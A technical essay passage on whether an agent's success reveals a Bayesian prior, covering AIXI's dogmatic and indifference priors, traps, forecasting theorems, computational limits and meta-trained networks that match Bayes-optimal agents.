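The theorem applies only at histories consistent with π, and only while π's expected future reward exceeds ε. Two corollaries remove the second restriction. The first covers computable policies and agents with endless lifetimes. After enough steps, all later rewards together count for less than any chosen margin. If each reward counts 1 percent less than the one before, 459 steps are enough for a margin of 0.01. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a positive expected reward after each one, so some ε is smaller than all of these expected rewards. A dogmatic prior with that ε makes the agent copy π for the first 459 steps. The second corollary covers agents with finite lifetimes, where the same method works for every policy, computable or not, and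 for the whole lifetime.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which makes every policy optimal for a given finite lifetime. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons at each of *m* steps. For each program, the new prior includes 2^*m* equally weighted versions, each swapping the buttons at a different set of steps. Whichever button the agent presses, the underlying program is equally likely to receive either one, and the agent's past experience doesn't help it predict the next swap. The agent's actions therefore don't affect its expected reward.

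| Result | Policies covered | Lifetime | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy environments | all | any | No policy dominates π |
| Dogmatic prior | computable | any | Only π's action is optimal, at histories consistent with π where the ordinary mixture expects π to earn more than ε |
| First corollary | computable | any | Every optimal policy has a value within a chosen margin of π's in every environment |
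| Second corollary | all | finite | Only π's action is optimal, at every history consistent with π |
| Indifference prior | all | finite | One prior makes all policies optimal |

An observer who finds a supporting prior for an agent in this class therefore learns very little. The prior may encode only the belief that following π is safe and that anything else leads to ruin, which restates the agent's policy. Admissibility does not show competence here either, since an agent that does nothing is also admissible.

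Replacing admissibility with a high average score does not avoid the problem. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI is the most intelligent agent on this measure if it uses the same prior. But suppose AIXI keeps its prior and the measure gives 99 percent of the weight to an environment where the reward is 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter note that with another choice of weights, doing nothing comes arbitrarily close to the maximum intelligence score.

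### Traps

Buddy environments and the dogmatic prior both depend on punishments that never end. An irreversible trap is a part of an environment that the agent can never leave. If the class has no traps, a mistake does limited harm and the agent can risk experimenting.

Suppose lever A reliably pays 0.2, while lever B is equally likely to always pay 0.9 or always pay nothing. Each reward counts 1 percent less than the one before. To an agent with these beliefs, staying with A is worth 0.2 and trying B once is worth about 0.55, because the agent can go back to A if B pays nothing. If the agent instead has a dogmatic prior in favour of A, with ε = 0.1, it stays with A. Trying B is worth nothing in the added environment, which lowers its average value to about 0.05.

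If the added environment withholds reward for only ten steps, trying B is worth 0.18 there and about 0.21 on average, so the agent tries B and learns whether it gives reward. If the delay is twenty steps, the average is just under 0.2 and the agent stays with A. A long enough delay therefore has the same effect as a trap on an agent with a fixed discount rate.

Hutter's positive results cover *ergodic Markov decision processes*, a class of environments in which agents can recover. In these environments the next percept depends only on the current percept and action, and some policy visits every state again and again. For a countable class of them and any prior that gives each a positive weight, the Bayes-optimal agent's average reward approaches the best possible in every environment as the agent's lifetime grows. If the lifetime is endless and rewards are discounted, Hutter's theorem also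 requires the agent to become more patient over time. A fixed discount rate doesn't meet this condition, but discount weights of 1/*k*² at step *k* do, because about half of the weight remaining at step *k* lies within the next *k* steps, a span that grows with *k*.

Admissibility can exclude policies in such a class. Bandit problems are one such class, and in the earlier game with two options and two rounds, a third rule dominated both UCB and Thompson sampling. But the argument then depends on the class. Someone who infers a prior from an agent's success must first show that the agent's world has no traps, and the real world has many, since people can die or destroy things they cannot replace.

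Recovery does not make the prior easier to identify either. Hutter's result holds for any positive weights, and a smaller weight on the true environment only weakens the guarantee on how quickly the agent catches up. This matches the earlier result that a policy with low regret everywhere is nearly optimal under every prior. When there are traps, an agent's choice can reveal which risks it takes seriously, but in the class of all computable environments, almost any choice is optimal under some dogmatic prior.

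### Low regret among all computable environments

Requiring low regret directly over the full class would rule out every policy, because the class includes pairs of environments like the earlier pair, in which the first move can't be undone.

A weaker standard compares the agent at each step with the best policy *from that point on*, and requires the average shortfall to approach zero. AIXI fails this test in some environments because it explores too little. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds phases of exploration to a Bayesian agent, passes in every environment in the class. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that the value of Thompson sampling converges to the optimal policy's in stochastic environments, and that its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps if the environment allows recovery from mistakes.

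So the agent that maximises expected reward under its prior can fail a standard of competence that agents with extra exploration meet. The standard is questionable, though, because Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can meet it by walking into traps. A robot that falls into a pit has no shortfall from then on, because no policy would earn anything there. They also point out that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it assigns a very high probability to their losing reward or being dangerous.

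### Simple priors

Allowing only simple priors would not rule out the dogmatic prior, even though that prior looks contrived. Simplicity here is measured by program length, which depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A machine designed around π can give the punishing environment a very short program and hence a high weight.

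Leike and Hutter measure how unnatural such a machine is by the number of extra bits one machine needs to run the other's programs. With ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run programs written for the original. In the other direction, the number of extra bits is about the combined length of the shortest descriptions of π and ε, plus a fixed amount for the original machine. A limit on this number would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but it could still allow one about "always press left", which has a very short description. Someone would also have to choose the original machine. Markus Müller tried to find a natural one by looking at how easily machines simulate each other, but the stationary distribution he needed does not exist.

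With a fixed machine, we can ask whether an agent is optimal under one particular prior, and the answer can be no. But the observer then supplies the prior, whereas the complete class theorem was supposed to let us derive one from the agent's behaviour.

### Treatment decisions with incomplete evidence

Every policy can be admissible even without programs, traps or a long series of actions. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) studies a government choosing what share of its population will receive a new treatment. Welfare is the average of the result if everyone receives it and the result if nobody does, weighted by that share. The data are normally distributed with a known covariance.

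For example, a government sees one estimate of the treatment's effect in a neighbouring country. It knows only that the effect at home differs from the neighbour's by at most 1. If the neighbour's true effect is 0.3, the effect at home could be anything from −0.7 to 1.3. Even unlimited data from the neighbour would not show whether the treatment helps at home, a situation economists call *partial identification*.

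Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every decision rule is then admissible. Suppose a rival rule dominates the original. For any true effect between −1 and 1 in the neighbouring country, the treatment might help or harm at home. Because it might help, the rival must treat at least as many people on average as the original, and because it might harm, at most as many. The two rules must therefore treat the same average share for every effect in that range. Normal distributions have a property called *completeness*, which implies that two rules with equal averages across such a range agree at almost every possible estimate, so the rival is the original rule.

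Even a government that ignores the estimate and tosses a coin is therefore following an undominated rule. Treating everyone when the estimate exceeds 10, and tossing a coin otherwise, would do harm if the neighbour's true effect is 0 and the effect at home is negative, because an estimate above 10 would still have a tiny positive probability. If the error in the estimate were instead uniform between −1 and 1, an estimate above 2 would prove that the treatment helps at home. A government could then treat everyone when the estimate is above 2, treat nobody when it is below −2, and toss a coin in between. This rule would dominate tossing a coin every time.

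The theorem requires that the effect at home could have either sign for some open set of possible means of the data. If the estimate concerns the home country, a classic result by Karlin and Rubin applies, and only rules that treat everyone above some cutoff and nobody below it can be admissible. As in the coin problem, dominance depends on a known connection between what the agent sees and what is good for it.

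Worst-case regret still separates good rules from bad ones here. Tossing a coin can have unlimited regret, since on average it loses half the effect at home, or 50 if the effect is 100. If the standard error is below about 0.8, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, but infinitely many rules reach it. With a standard error of 0.5, one of these rules treats nobody when the estimate is below −0.94, everybody when it is above 0.94, and a steadily rising share in between. Another never quite treats everybody, however high the estimate. Someone who knows only that a government minimises worst-case regret therefore could not predict what it would do with a given estimate.

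### Predicting without acting

A forecaster who only watches a sequence has an advantage over an agent that acts, because the forecaster sees the next symbol, and so any evidence against its forecast, whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter note that when a forecaster uses a universal prior to predict a deterministic computable sequence of bits, changing the universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. They show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

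Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, proves a complete class theorem for forecasters. The theorem holds for any set of processes that generate sequences from a finite alphabet, as long as the set contains the true process. The forecaster states a probability for each possible next symbol. Its loss is the long-run average, over the data and over time, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and its forecasts.

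Ryabko shows that for any forecaster, there is a Bayesian whose prior covers at most countably many processes from the class and whose total loss after *n* symbols exceeds the forecaster's by at most 8 log *n* plus smaller terms, whichever process in the class is the true one. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. Any excess per symbol tends to zero, so in the long run the Bayesian does at least as well as the forecaster on every process in the class. Such Bayesians therefore form an *essentially complete* class, which means that for every forecaster, some member does at least as well.

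In one of Ryabko's examples, the class contains every fixed sequence of zeros and ones in which the long-run share of ones is one third. A forecaster who always assigns probability 1/3 to the next symbol being a one has a loss of about 0.92 bits per symbol, the lowest possible in the worst case. A Bayesian who believes that the sequence is determined, and spreads a prior over countably many candidates, can match this loss. That match does not show that the first forecaster also believes the sequence is determined.

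Admissibility remains uninformative in this problem, though sometimes because no forecaster is admissible rather than because all are. This happens when no forecaster can bring its loss to zero for every process in the class. Every forecaster then has a positive loss for some process. Averaging its probabilities with that process's own reduces the loss for that process to zero and adds at most one bit to the total loss for any other, which is negligible over an endless sequence. The improved forecaster still has a positive loss for another process, so it can be improved in the same way, and this can be repeated forever.

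If zero loss is possible throughout the class, every forecaster that achieves it is admissible. This applies to the class of all computable processes because that class is countable. A Bayesian who gives the true process weight *w* loses at most log(1/*w*) in total, so every full-support prior achieves zero loss per symbol, and we cannot tell these priors apart by their success.

The weights can matter if the prior omits the true process. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros, and the prior covers only sequences of *k* zeros followed by endless ones, for each *k*. With weights proportional to 1/*k*², the total loss after 100 zeros is about 7 bits. With weights of 2^−*k*, it is 99 bits, and the forecaster never learns to expect another zero. An observer could easily tell these two priors apart.

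Ryabko also proves that the theorem can fail if the data may come from outside the class and the forecaster only has to do as well as the best member. His counterexample uses three symbols and an uncountable class of experts. Each expert has one fixed sequence of zeros and ones, in which the long-run share of ones is *p*. As long as the data match that sequence, the expert assigns probability *p* to the next symbol being a one. After any mismatch, it predicts twos forever.

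On a typical sequence of this kind, a Bayesian who combines these experts incurs loss both from the best expert's own uncertainty and from having to find that expert. With *p* = 0.1, the total is about 0.94 bits per symbol, compared with 0.47 for the best expert. A simple forecaster can match the best expert in the long run on any data by averaging three predictions: a coin with bias *p*, equal chances for all three symbols, and a mixture that predicts twos forever from some point on. No prior over the experts themselves does as well.

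## Programs with limited memory and computing time

The agents considered so far could follow any policy, however much memory or computing time it required. Real agents have limited resources, so they must choose from a smaller set of policies, and the proof of the finite theorem depends on the shape of the set of available policies.

### Three programs and no coin

*Complete Class* includes an example with two environments and three deterministic programs. Program A earns 2 in both environments. Program B earns 1 in environment 1 and 10 in environment 2, and program C earns 10 in environment 1 and 1 in environment 2. No program dominates another.

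If environment 1 has probability *p*, B earns 10 − 9*p* on average and C earns 1 + 9*p*. The higher of these is never below 5.5, so A is not optimal under any prior. It always falls short of the best program by at least 3.5.

The finite theorem avoids this case by letting the agent randomise. Choosing between B and C with a fair coin earns 5.5 in both environments, which dominates A. Any mixture that runs C with a probability from 1/9 to 8/9 also dominates A. A deterministic program cannot toss a coin, but it may be able to use something unrelated to the environment, such as the last digit of a clock. If the same problem comes up repeatedly, the program can alternate between B and C if it has one bit of memory to record which it ran last.

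An agent that can do none of these things may have a good reason to run A, which guarantees 2 while the other programs guarantee only 1, but an observer would find no prior behind this choice.

Even a program that can randomise can be undominated without being optimal under any prior. Suppose an agent presses either a left or a right button, twice. In environment 1 it earns 1 only if both presses are left, and in environment 2 only if both are right. The agent can toss coins, but it has no memory and does not know which press it is making. If it presses left with probability *q* each time, it earns *q*² on average in environment 1 and (1 − *q*)² in environment 2. With *q* = ½ it earns ¼ in each. No other memoryless program dominates this one, because changing *q* raises the value in one environment and lowers it in the other. But under any prior, either "always left" or "always right" earns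 at least ½ on average, so no prior makes the *q* = ½ program optimal. An agent that could remember its first toss and repeat the press would earn ½ on average in both environments.

In general, an agent that mixes two programs has to store both and remember which one it picked. A limit on length or memory can therefore allow two programs but not their mixture, which makes the set of value vectors non-convex. The best feasible program for a full-support prior is still undominated by any other feasible program, because the proof doesn't use convexity. But without convexity, an undominated program may not be the best feasible program for any prior.

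### Best among which programs?

Suppose an agent sees nine flips of the coin from the earlier problem but remembers only the last. With an even prior, its best policy is to follow that flip, which earns 0.8 in both environments. The majority rule earns about 0.98 in both, so it dominates this policy. A Bayesian designer working within the memory limit would therefore choose a policy that no prior supports among all policies, although the designer's own prior supports it among the feasible ones.

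An observer who wants to recover an agent's prior must therefore know what else the agent could have done. For example, suppose an agent always guesses environment 1. If it cannot remember any flips, its only alternatives are to guess 2 or to guess at random, and its policy is optimal for any prior of at least 0.5 on environment 1. If it can use one flip, the prior must be at least 0.8. If it can use all nine, the prior must be at least 0.999996, because environment 1 must remain at least as likely as environment 2 even after nine tails. The same behaviour can therefore reflect a mild or an extreme prior, depending on how much the agent can remember.

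### When computing costs something

Another approach lets the agent run any program but reduces its payoff for the computing it uses. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass developed a version of game theory in which each player chooses a program and the payoff depends on the program's complexity as well as the outcome.

Suppose the agent loses 0.02 for each flip it examines. A program that reads all nine flips before taking the majority now earns 0.80 in either environment. A second program stops as soon as five flips have landed on the same side. It always makes the same guess as the first but reads only 6.2 flips on average, so it earns 0.86. A third program stops as soon as three flips have landed on the same side. It guesses wrong more often, but it earns 0.87 and dominates the other two.

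The first two programs had identical value vectors when only their guesses counted, but their vectors differ once a penalty for computing is subtracted from their payoffs. An observer who measures these net payoffs can therefore learn something about how an agent works that cannot be learned from its guesses.

If the agent can choose among finitely many programs by a coin toss that doesn't reduce net value, the set of net value vectors is convex again and the finite theorem applies. Each undominated choice then has a supporting prior, though to find it the observer needs to know how much is subtracted for running each program. If randomising also reduces net value, an undominated choice can again lack a supporting prior. In the three-program example, mixing B and C no longer dominates A once the toss reduces net value by more than 3.5.

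Halpern and Pass give a similar example with rock-paper-scissors, where randomising carries a larger penalty than playing a fixed move. No equilibrium exists. Against an opponent who randomises evenly, a player does better by playing a fixed move, but the opponent can then beat that move.

Penalizing computation also leaves open who finds the best program. An agent could work out how long to think, but that takes time too, and so does deciding how much time to spend on it. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, mentions the criticism that this regress has no principled stopping point.

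### How hard it is to be Bayesian

A Bayes-optimal agent has to plan, and planning can take a lot of computation even in small problems. Ortega considers a system with two possible actions and two possible observations that acts once a second for a minute. To plan by working backwards from the last step, it has to make (4⁶⁰ − 1)/3 decisions, or about 4.4 × 10³⁵. A computer making 10¹⁸ decisions per second would need about 14 billion years.

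Many problems have structure that makes the calculation much shorter, so complexity theorists ask how the difficulty grows in the worst case. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, summarise the main results on planning:

- If the agent always sees the full state of the environment, planning is *P-complete*. Algorithms can solve it in a time that grows as a power of the problem's size, but it is among the hardest problems of that kind.
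- If the agent sees only part of the state, deciding whether some policy earns more than a given amount is *PSPACE-complete*, provided the number of steps is no larger than the problem's description. This makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. It remains so even if the agent's actions affect only what it learns and never change the hidden state.
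- If the agent sees only part of the state and the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm solves every case.

Updating beliefs can be hard even without planning. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, which describe how uncertain quantities influence one another, is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard too.

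Approximation does not help, as an example shows. A box contains *n* hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off. A circuit that the agent can inspect lights a lamp for certain settings of the switches, and the lamp also lights by accident with probability 1/4ⁿ. The agent sees the lamp on and must estimate the probability that the switches are at one of those settings. If no such setting exists, the answer is 0. If at least one exists, the circuit lights the lamp with probability at least 1/2ⁿ, which is so much more likely than an accident that the answer is at least 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ). With 20 switches, that is more than 0.999999. An agent that could estimate the answer to within 0.4 could therefore tell whether any setting works, and deciding that is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

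These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out that a particular agent is Bayesian. But they make it unlikely that an efficient program could compute posteriors in every describable problem. If such a program does well across a broad class of problems, it probably relies on shortcuts that suit that class.

### No program is AIXI

AIXI is the Bayesian agent with a prior over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove by contradiction that no program can compute its policy, even with unlimited memory and time, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

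1. Define an environment that runs the program alongside the agent. It pays 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do. After the first deviation it pays 1 forever.
2. This environment is computable, so the prior gives it some positive weight *w*.
3. If AIXI acts in this environment, it never deviates, and it earns nothing. It learns to predict this, so the reward it expects from carrying on falls towards 0.
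4. The environment predicts every percept with certainty, so evidence never lowers its weight below *w*. Deviating is therefore always worth at least *w*.
5. Eventually the agent expects less than *w* from carrying on. It should then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

For an agent with an endless lifetime, the argument requires only that the prior give every environment positive weight. No program is therefore Bayes-optimal for *any* full-support prior over the computable environments, even though buddy environments make every program admissible in this setting. The equivalence between admissibility and Bayes-optimality for some full-support prior holds in finite problems but fails here for every program.

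The dogmatic prior is not a counterexample, because it makes AIXI copy a policy only while AIXI expects more than ε reward from that policy. The environment in the proof lowers this expectation below any ε.

A weaker requirement is that a program can approximate the agent. A function is *limit-computable* if some program makes a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though we may not know when it has settled. Leike and Hutter think that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable if it is to guide practical research.

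By default, AIXI is not limit-computable, for two reasons. First, two actions may have exactly equal value, and ever closer estimates can never confirm a tie. Second, the usual definition for infinite lifetimes counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever, but some of the programs in AIXI's class may stop producing percepts. Leike and Hutter avoid both problems by accepting an action within ε of the best and counting every reward received before a program stops. The resulting agent is limit-computable, but it may still not be computable, because for some universal machines an agent within 1/9 of optimal would have to solve the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program ever stops.

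### Agents that can predict one another

The adversarial environment in the proof has to simulate the agent, so an agent that reasons about other agents like itself runs into the same difficulty. Suppose two players each run the other's program to predict its next move. Each simulation contains another, so neither program finishes. A Bayesian player also needs a prior that gives some weight to the opponent's actual strategy. Game theorists call this a *grain of truth*. If the opponent is also Bayesian, its strategy may be harder to compute than any strategy the prior covers.

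In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy, as well as Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class itself.

Their programs can consult a *reflective oracle*, which answers whether a program will produce a given output with a probability above some threshold. The difficult case is a program that uses the oracle to find out which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, then produces the other. Any definite answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. Here it gives each answer with equal probability, so the program produces each output half the time and the answers are consistent.

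The same device removes the problem of ties. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle whether a certain program outputs the first action with probability above ½. The program does so with probability ½(1 + *d*), where *d* is the first action's value minus the second's, so the oracle picks the better action. If the two are equally good, the oracle may pick at random, and either choice is optimal. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so the strategies that use them are too.

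This result shows that Bayesian players can hold consistent beliefs about one another, which earlier impossibility theorems had made doubtful. It starts with priors and derives strategies from them, so it does not show that every successful strategy in the class is Bayesian. It is also far from practical, because nobody knows how long to wait for an approximation to settle. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to justify the assumption that all the players use the same oracle.

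They also apply the construction to an agent that replaces planning with self-prediction. It predicts its own later actions the same way it predicts everything else, then chooses the best next action given that prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose hypotheses describe a whole universe, including the agent. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Complete class theorems do not cover this case directly, because they compare the value vectors of policies in fixed environments, and here the environment contains another copy of the policy and so changes with it.

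### Three programs for one majority vote

Limits on computation can make a Bayesian calculation impossible, but we can also use them to infer something about the internals of an agent that succeeds. For example, three programs might all follow the majority rule for nine flips.

The first program is a look-up table with 512 rows, each giving the guess for one sequence of nine flips. The second keeps a count of heads minus tails and guesses 1 if the result is positive. The third starts with a probability of 0.5 for environment 1, updates it by Bayes' rule after each flip, and guesses 1 if the final probability is above 0.5.

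All three programs make the same guess after every sequence, so they have the same value vector and the same supporting priors, from 0.2 to 0.8. The third program would also make the same guesses if it started from a prior of 0.7, so its guesses do not reveal which prior it contains.

An observer can compute a posterior from the count only by supplying the prior and each coin's probability of heads. With the coins above and an even prior, the odds of environment 1 are 4 raised to the power of the count, so a count of 4 means a probability of 0.996. If the coins instead landed heads with probability 0.6 and 0.4, the same counter would still follow the best rule, but a count of 4 would mean a probability of only 0.835.

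In an example from Ortega, a forecaster knows nothing about a coin's bias and starts with a uniform prior over all values from 0 to 1. After *h* heads in *t* flips, the forecaster's probability of heads on the next flip is (*h* + 1)/(*t* + 2). A program that keeps two counts and does one division therefore makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian who weighs infinitely many hypotheses.

### What the program has to remember

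A program's behaviour does require some memory if the flips arrive one at a time. The program must be in different internal states after two partial sequences if adding the same flips to both could require different final guesses. The table gives the number of states that any program following the majority rule exactly must distinguish, assuming it knows how many flips remain.

| Flips seen | Possible sequences | Different posteriors | States the program must distinguish |
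|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 128 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 | 2 |

For the first five flips, the program must distinguish every number of heads, and so every value of the posterior. Anyone who knew the coins and the prior could compute the posterior from the program's internal state. This inference from behaviour to internals holds for every program that follows the rule, including one that looks the answer up in a table at the end.

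After five heads the majority is settled, and the program can forget everything except that heads has won. The posterior for environment 1 is then about 0.999, and four tails in a row would lower it to 0.8 without changing the guess. If the agent instead earned its payoff by stating an accurate probability, the program would need all ten values at the end.

Programs also need less memory if we allow small errors. A program that stops once one side leads by two, and otherwise follows the last flip, never needs more than four states. It is right about 94 percent of the time in both environments, compared with 98 percent for the majority rule. General theorems can derive memory requirements from low regret, but they too must allow for programs that trade a little accuracy for lower memory use.

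If all nine flips arrive together, the program does not need to remember anything between flips. Ortega describes how to unroll a machine that reuses a small circuit at each step into one large circuit that computes the same function in a single pass. The intermediate counts then become signals inside the large circuit, and a different circuit for the same function may not contain them. So the argument from memory depends on how the evidence reaches the agent as well as on what the agent does with it.

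### Rationalising and generating

In response to *Complete Class*, Jessica Taylor objected that weights can rationalise an outcome without having generated it. The majority vote is an example, because an even prior rationalises all three programs but only the third uses it.

Even when only one prior supports a choice, that prior may permit the choice without explaining it. Suppose an agent can randomise between programs B and C. Its average payoffs in the two environments then add up to 11, and an agent that maximises their product, as in Nash bargaining, chooses between the programs with a fair coin and earns 5.5 in each environment. The only prior that supports this mixture is 0.5, but a Bayesian with that prior would be indifferent between the even mixture, every other mixture, and running B every time.

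Demski, who accepted Taylor's objection, wanted to understand what alternative to Bayesian decision theory the analogy with bargaining would produce. A later comment in the discussion suggests a possible starting point. Bargainers with different ideas of fairness sometimes have reason to refuse a Pareto improvement, since accepting every such offer would let others exploit them. A decision theory built on this idea would reject the premise of the complete class theorem.

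### Excluding look-up tables

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* builds on the idea that a limit on the length of the three programs might distinguish them if behaviour alone cannot. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent has three parts: a model of the world that works roughly like Bayesian inference, a module that plans, and a representation of what the agent values.

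A look-up table can reproduce the behaviour of any agent over a finite period, so performance alone cannot exclude it. But the table needs a row for every sequence of observations, which means 512 rows for nine flips and more than 10¹⁸ for 60. The counter's program hardly grows over the same range. Altair therefore proposes to keep only the policies that both perform well and have a description shorter than some limit.

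He hopes to prove that the surviving policies have more agent structure with longer running times, smaller shortfalls from ideal performance and tighter length limits. The limit must not fall below the length of a true agent, or there might be no policies left that perform well. Ideally, a formula would take a system's number of parameters, running time and performance, and return the least agent structure it must have.

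This is still a research programme. Altair writes that it is not even a conjecture yet, because most of the objects in it, including the degree of agent structure, are undefined. He allows that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting.

In the majority-vote example, a limit on program length rules out the table, but a tighter limit would not favour the program that computes a posterior, because the counter is at least as short. Altair describes a similar case in which the environments are mazes without loops. An agent can always get out by following the left wall, without a map or a plan. Altair's response is to require a more diverse class of environments, in which no single trick works everywhere.

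It is unknown how diverse the class must be. Altair also considers testing policies in a larger class than the original, where a finite table would lack the necessary rows. The table would fail this test, but the counter would pass in any new environment where counting heads is still the right thing to do.

Limits on running time can work against limits on program length. A short program may take far too long to run, as an exhaustive search through Ortega's minute of decisions would. Storing answers in advance is a common way to save time, so a process that selects for quick responses may favour the tables that Altair's length limit is meant to exclude.

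## Neural networks trained on many tasks: a case where the prior is known

So far an observer has had to infer a supporting prior from an agent's policy and could not check the answer. Someone who trains a neural network on many tasks can check it, because they chose how often each task would come up. If the training succeeds completely, the network's policy is Bayes-optimal for a prior that matches those frequencies. Researchers can then compare the network with an exact Bayesian agent that has the same prior, and they can examine the internal workings of both.

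### Training as an average over a prior

Suppose a trainer picks a coin from a collection with different biases, flips it 20 times, and has a neural network predict the probability of heads before each flip. The trainer adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the log loss of its forecasts, clears its memory, and repeats the process with another coin. The network's input never identifies the coin. After millions of coins, the trainer fixes the weights, and the network must then learn about each new coin from its flips alone. Researchers call this *meta-learning*, because one learning process produces another.

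Let P(θ) be the probability of drawing task θ, and P(*x* | θ) the probability that this task produces the sequence *x*. A forecaster π gives the whole sequence a probability π(*x*), which is the product of its probabilities for the symbols that occurred, and its loss is −log π(*x*). Its average loss over tasks and sequences is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_*x* P(*x* | θ) [−log π(*x*)] = −Σ_*x* P(*x*) log π(*x*),

where P(*x*) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(*x* | θ). The right-hand side is lowest when π(*x*) equals P(*x*) for every sequence. The forecast for the next symbol is then P(past and next)/P(past), which is the average of the tasks' own forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use this argument to explain why such networks behave as if they had a probabilistic model.

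The trainer supplies the weights for the environments, and a policy with the best average under those weights is Bayes-optimal by definition. The argument therefore doesn't need a complete class theorem, which would show that such weights exist for a policy that no other policy dominates. The argument does assume that the network can compute the best forecasts and has enough memory, and that training finds the right network parameters.

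How an agent is scored also affects which policy training favours. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to train an agent on bandit problems. If the trainer rewards the agent for its payoffs, the best policy is Bayes-optimal. If the trainer instead scores it on predicting what an expert who knows the task would do, the best policy is Thompson sampling, because the agent must match the probability that the expert would choose each option. An observer who assumed that this second agent was maximising its payoffs could find no full-support prior under which its behaviour is optimal, as in the earlier two-round game.

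Forecasts reveal much more about a prior than guesses do. The table gives the best probability of heads under three priors over a coin's bias. The uniform prior gives every bias equal weight, the U-shaped one gives more weight to coins that nearly always land the same way, and the skewed one gives more weight to coins that rarely land heads.

| Prior over the bias | Before any flip | After one head | After 15 heads in 19 flips |
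|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| U-shaped, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Skewed, Beta(1, 5) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

If every flip so far has landed heads, the product of an optimal forecaster's first two forecasts is the prior average of the squared bias, the product of the first three is the prior average of the cubed bias, and so on. The forecasts over 20 flips therefore determine the first 20 of these averages. The observer still can't identify the prior exactly, because priors that agree on all 20 averages lead to the same forecasts, but the remaining uncertainty is far smaller than a range from 0.2 to 0.8.

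### Comparing a network with an exact Bayesian

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran this comparison on 14 kinds of task for which they could compute the optimal policy. Ten were forecasting tasks, including the three in the table and others with three-way choices or continuous measurements, and four were bandit problems with two options. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The agents were *recurrent networks*, which read one input at a time and carry a memory state from each step to the next.

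They compared forecasts by adding up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the Bayesian agent's probabilities and the network's over an episode. They compared bandit agents by total reward, because two optimal agents may choose different options. They trained ten networks on each kind of task and tested them on 500 episodes. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents. During training, networks that started with different random weights converged on the same behaviour. In the examples shown, the match continued to 30 steps, ten more than in training.

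The internal comparison uses the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if we can translate each state of the second into a state of the first, so that the translated states change in step with the originals and lead to the same outputs. In the coin task, the Bayesian's state is two numbers that start at the parameters of the prior. One goes up by one after each head, and the other after each tail. Mikulik and colleagues first compressed each network's state to the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian's. They then trained a small second network to translate between the two, and measured how well the states and outputs matched after translation.

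Translating the network's states into the Bayesian's worked well, but a good match in this direction is almost automatic when the network behaves optimally and its state contains enough information to compute the counts. The match doesn't show how the network produces its forecasts.

In a stricter test, the researchers translated in the opposite direction. They put translated Bayesian states into the network, set the rest of its memory to average values, and let it produce an output. The outputs did not always match the Bayesian's. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks distinguish between sequences that the Bayesian treats as the same. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but a network may store them as different states, and then no single state translated from those counts can match both. Setting the rest of the memory to average values could also have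 removed something the network needed.

Training would not have prevented such extra distinctions, because the loss does not penalise a network for storing more information than the task requires. Ortega and colleagues had made the same point about a network of 20 memory cells trained on coin flips. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid much like the grid of possible counts. However, they warned that training runs with different starting weights can produce different state machines.

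In the bandit tasks, the states of an untrained network with random weights often matched the Bayesian's states about as well as a trained network's did. A large random network tends to give every history its own memory state, so a flexible enough translator can compute the counts from that state. The compression to a few dimensions is also little evidence of training, because those dimensions captured 93 to 98 percent of the variation in untrained networks and 88 to 97 percent in trained ones.

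The experiment therefore confirms the prediction about behaviour very well. It also shows that the trained networks retain the information a Bayesian would use, but gives weaker evidence that they use it in the same form. A network need not store the prior separately in its memory. A network that counts heads and tails can apply the skewed prior by using a different formula to turn its counts into forecasts.

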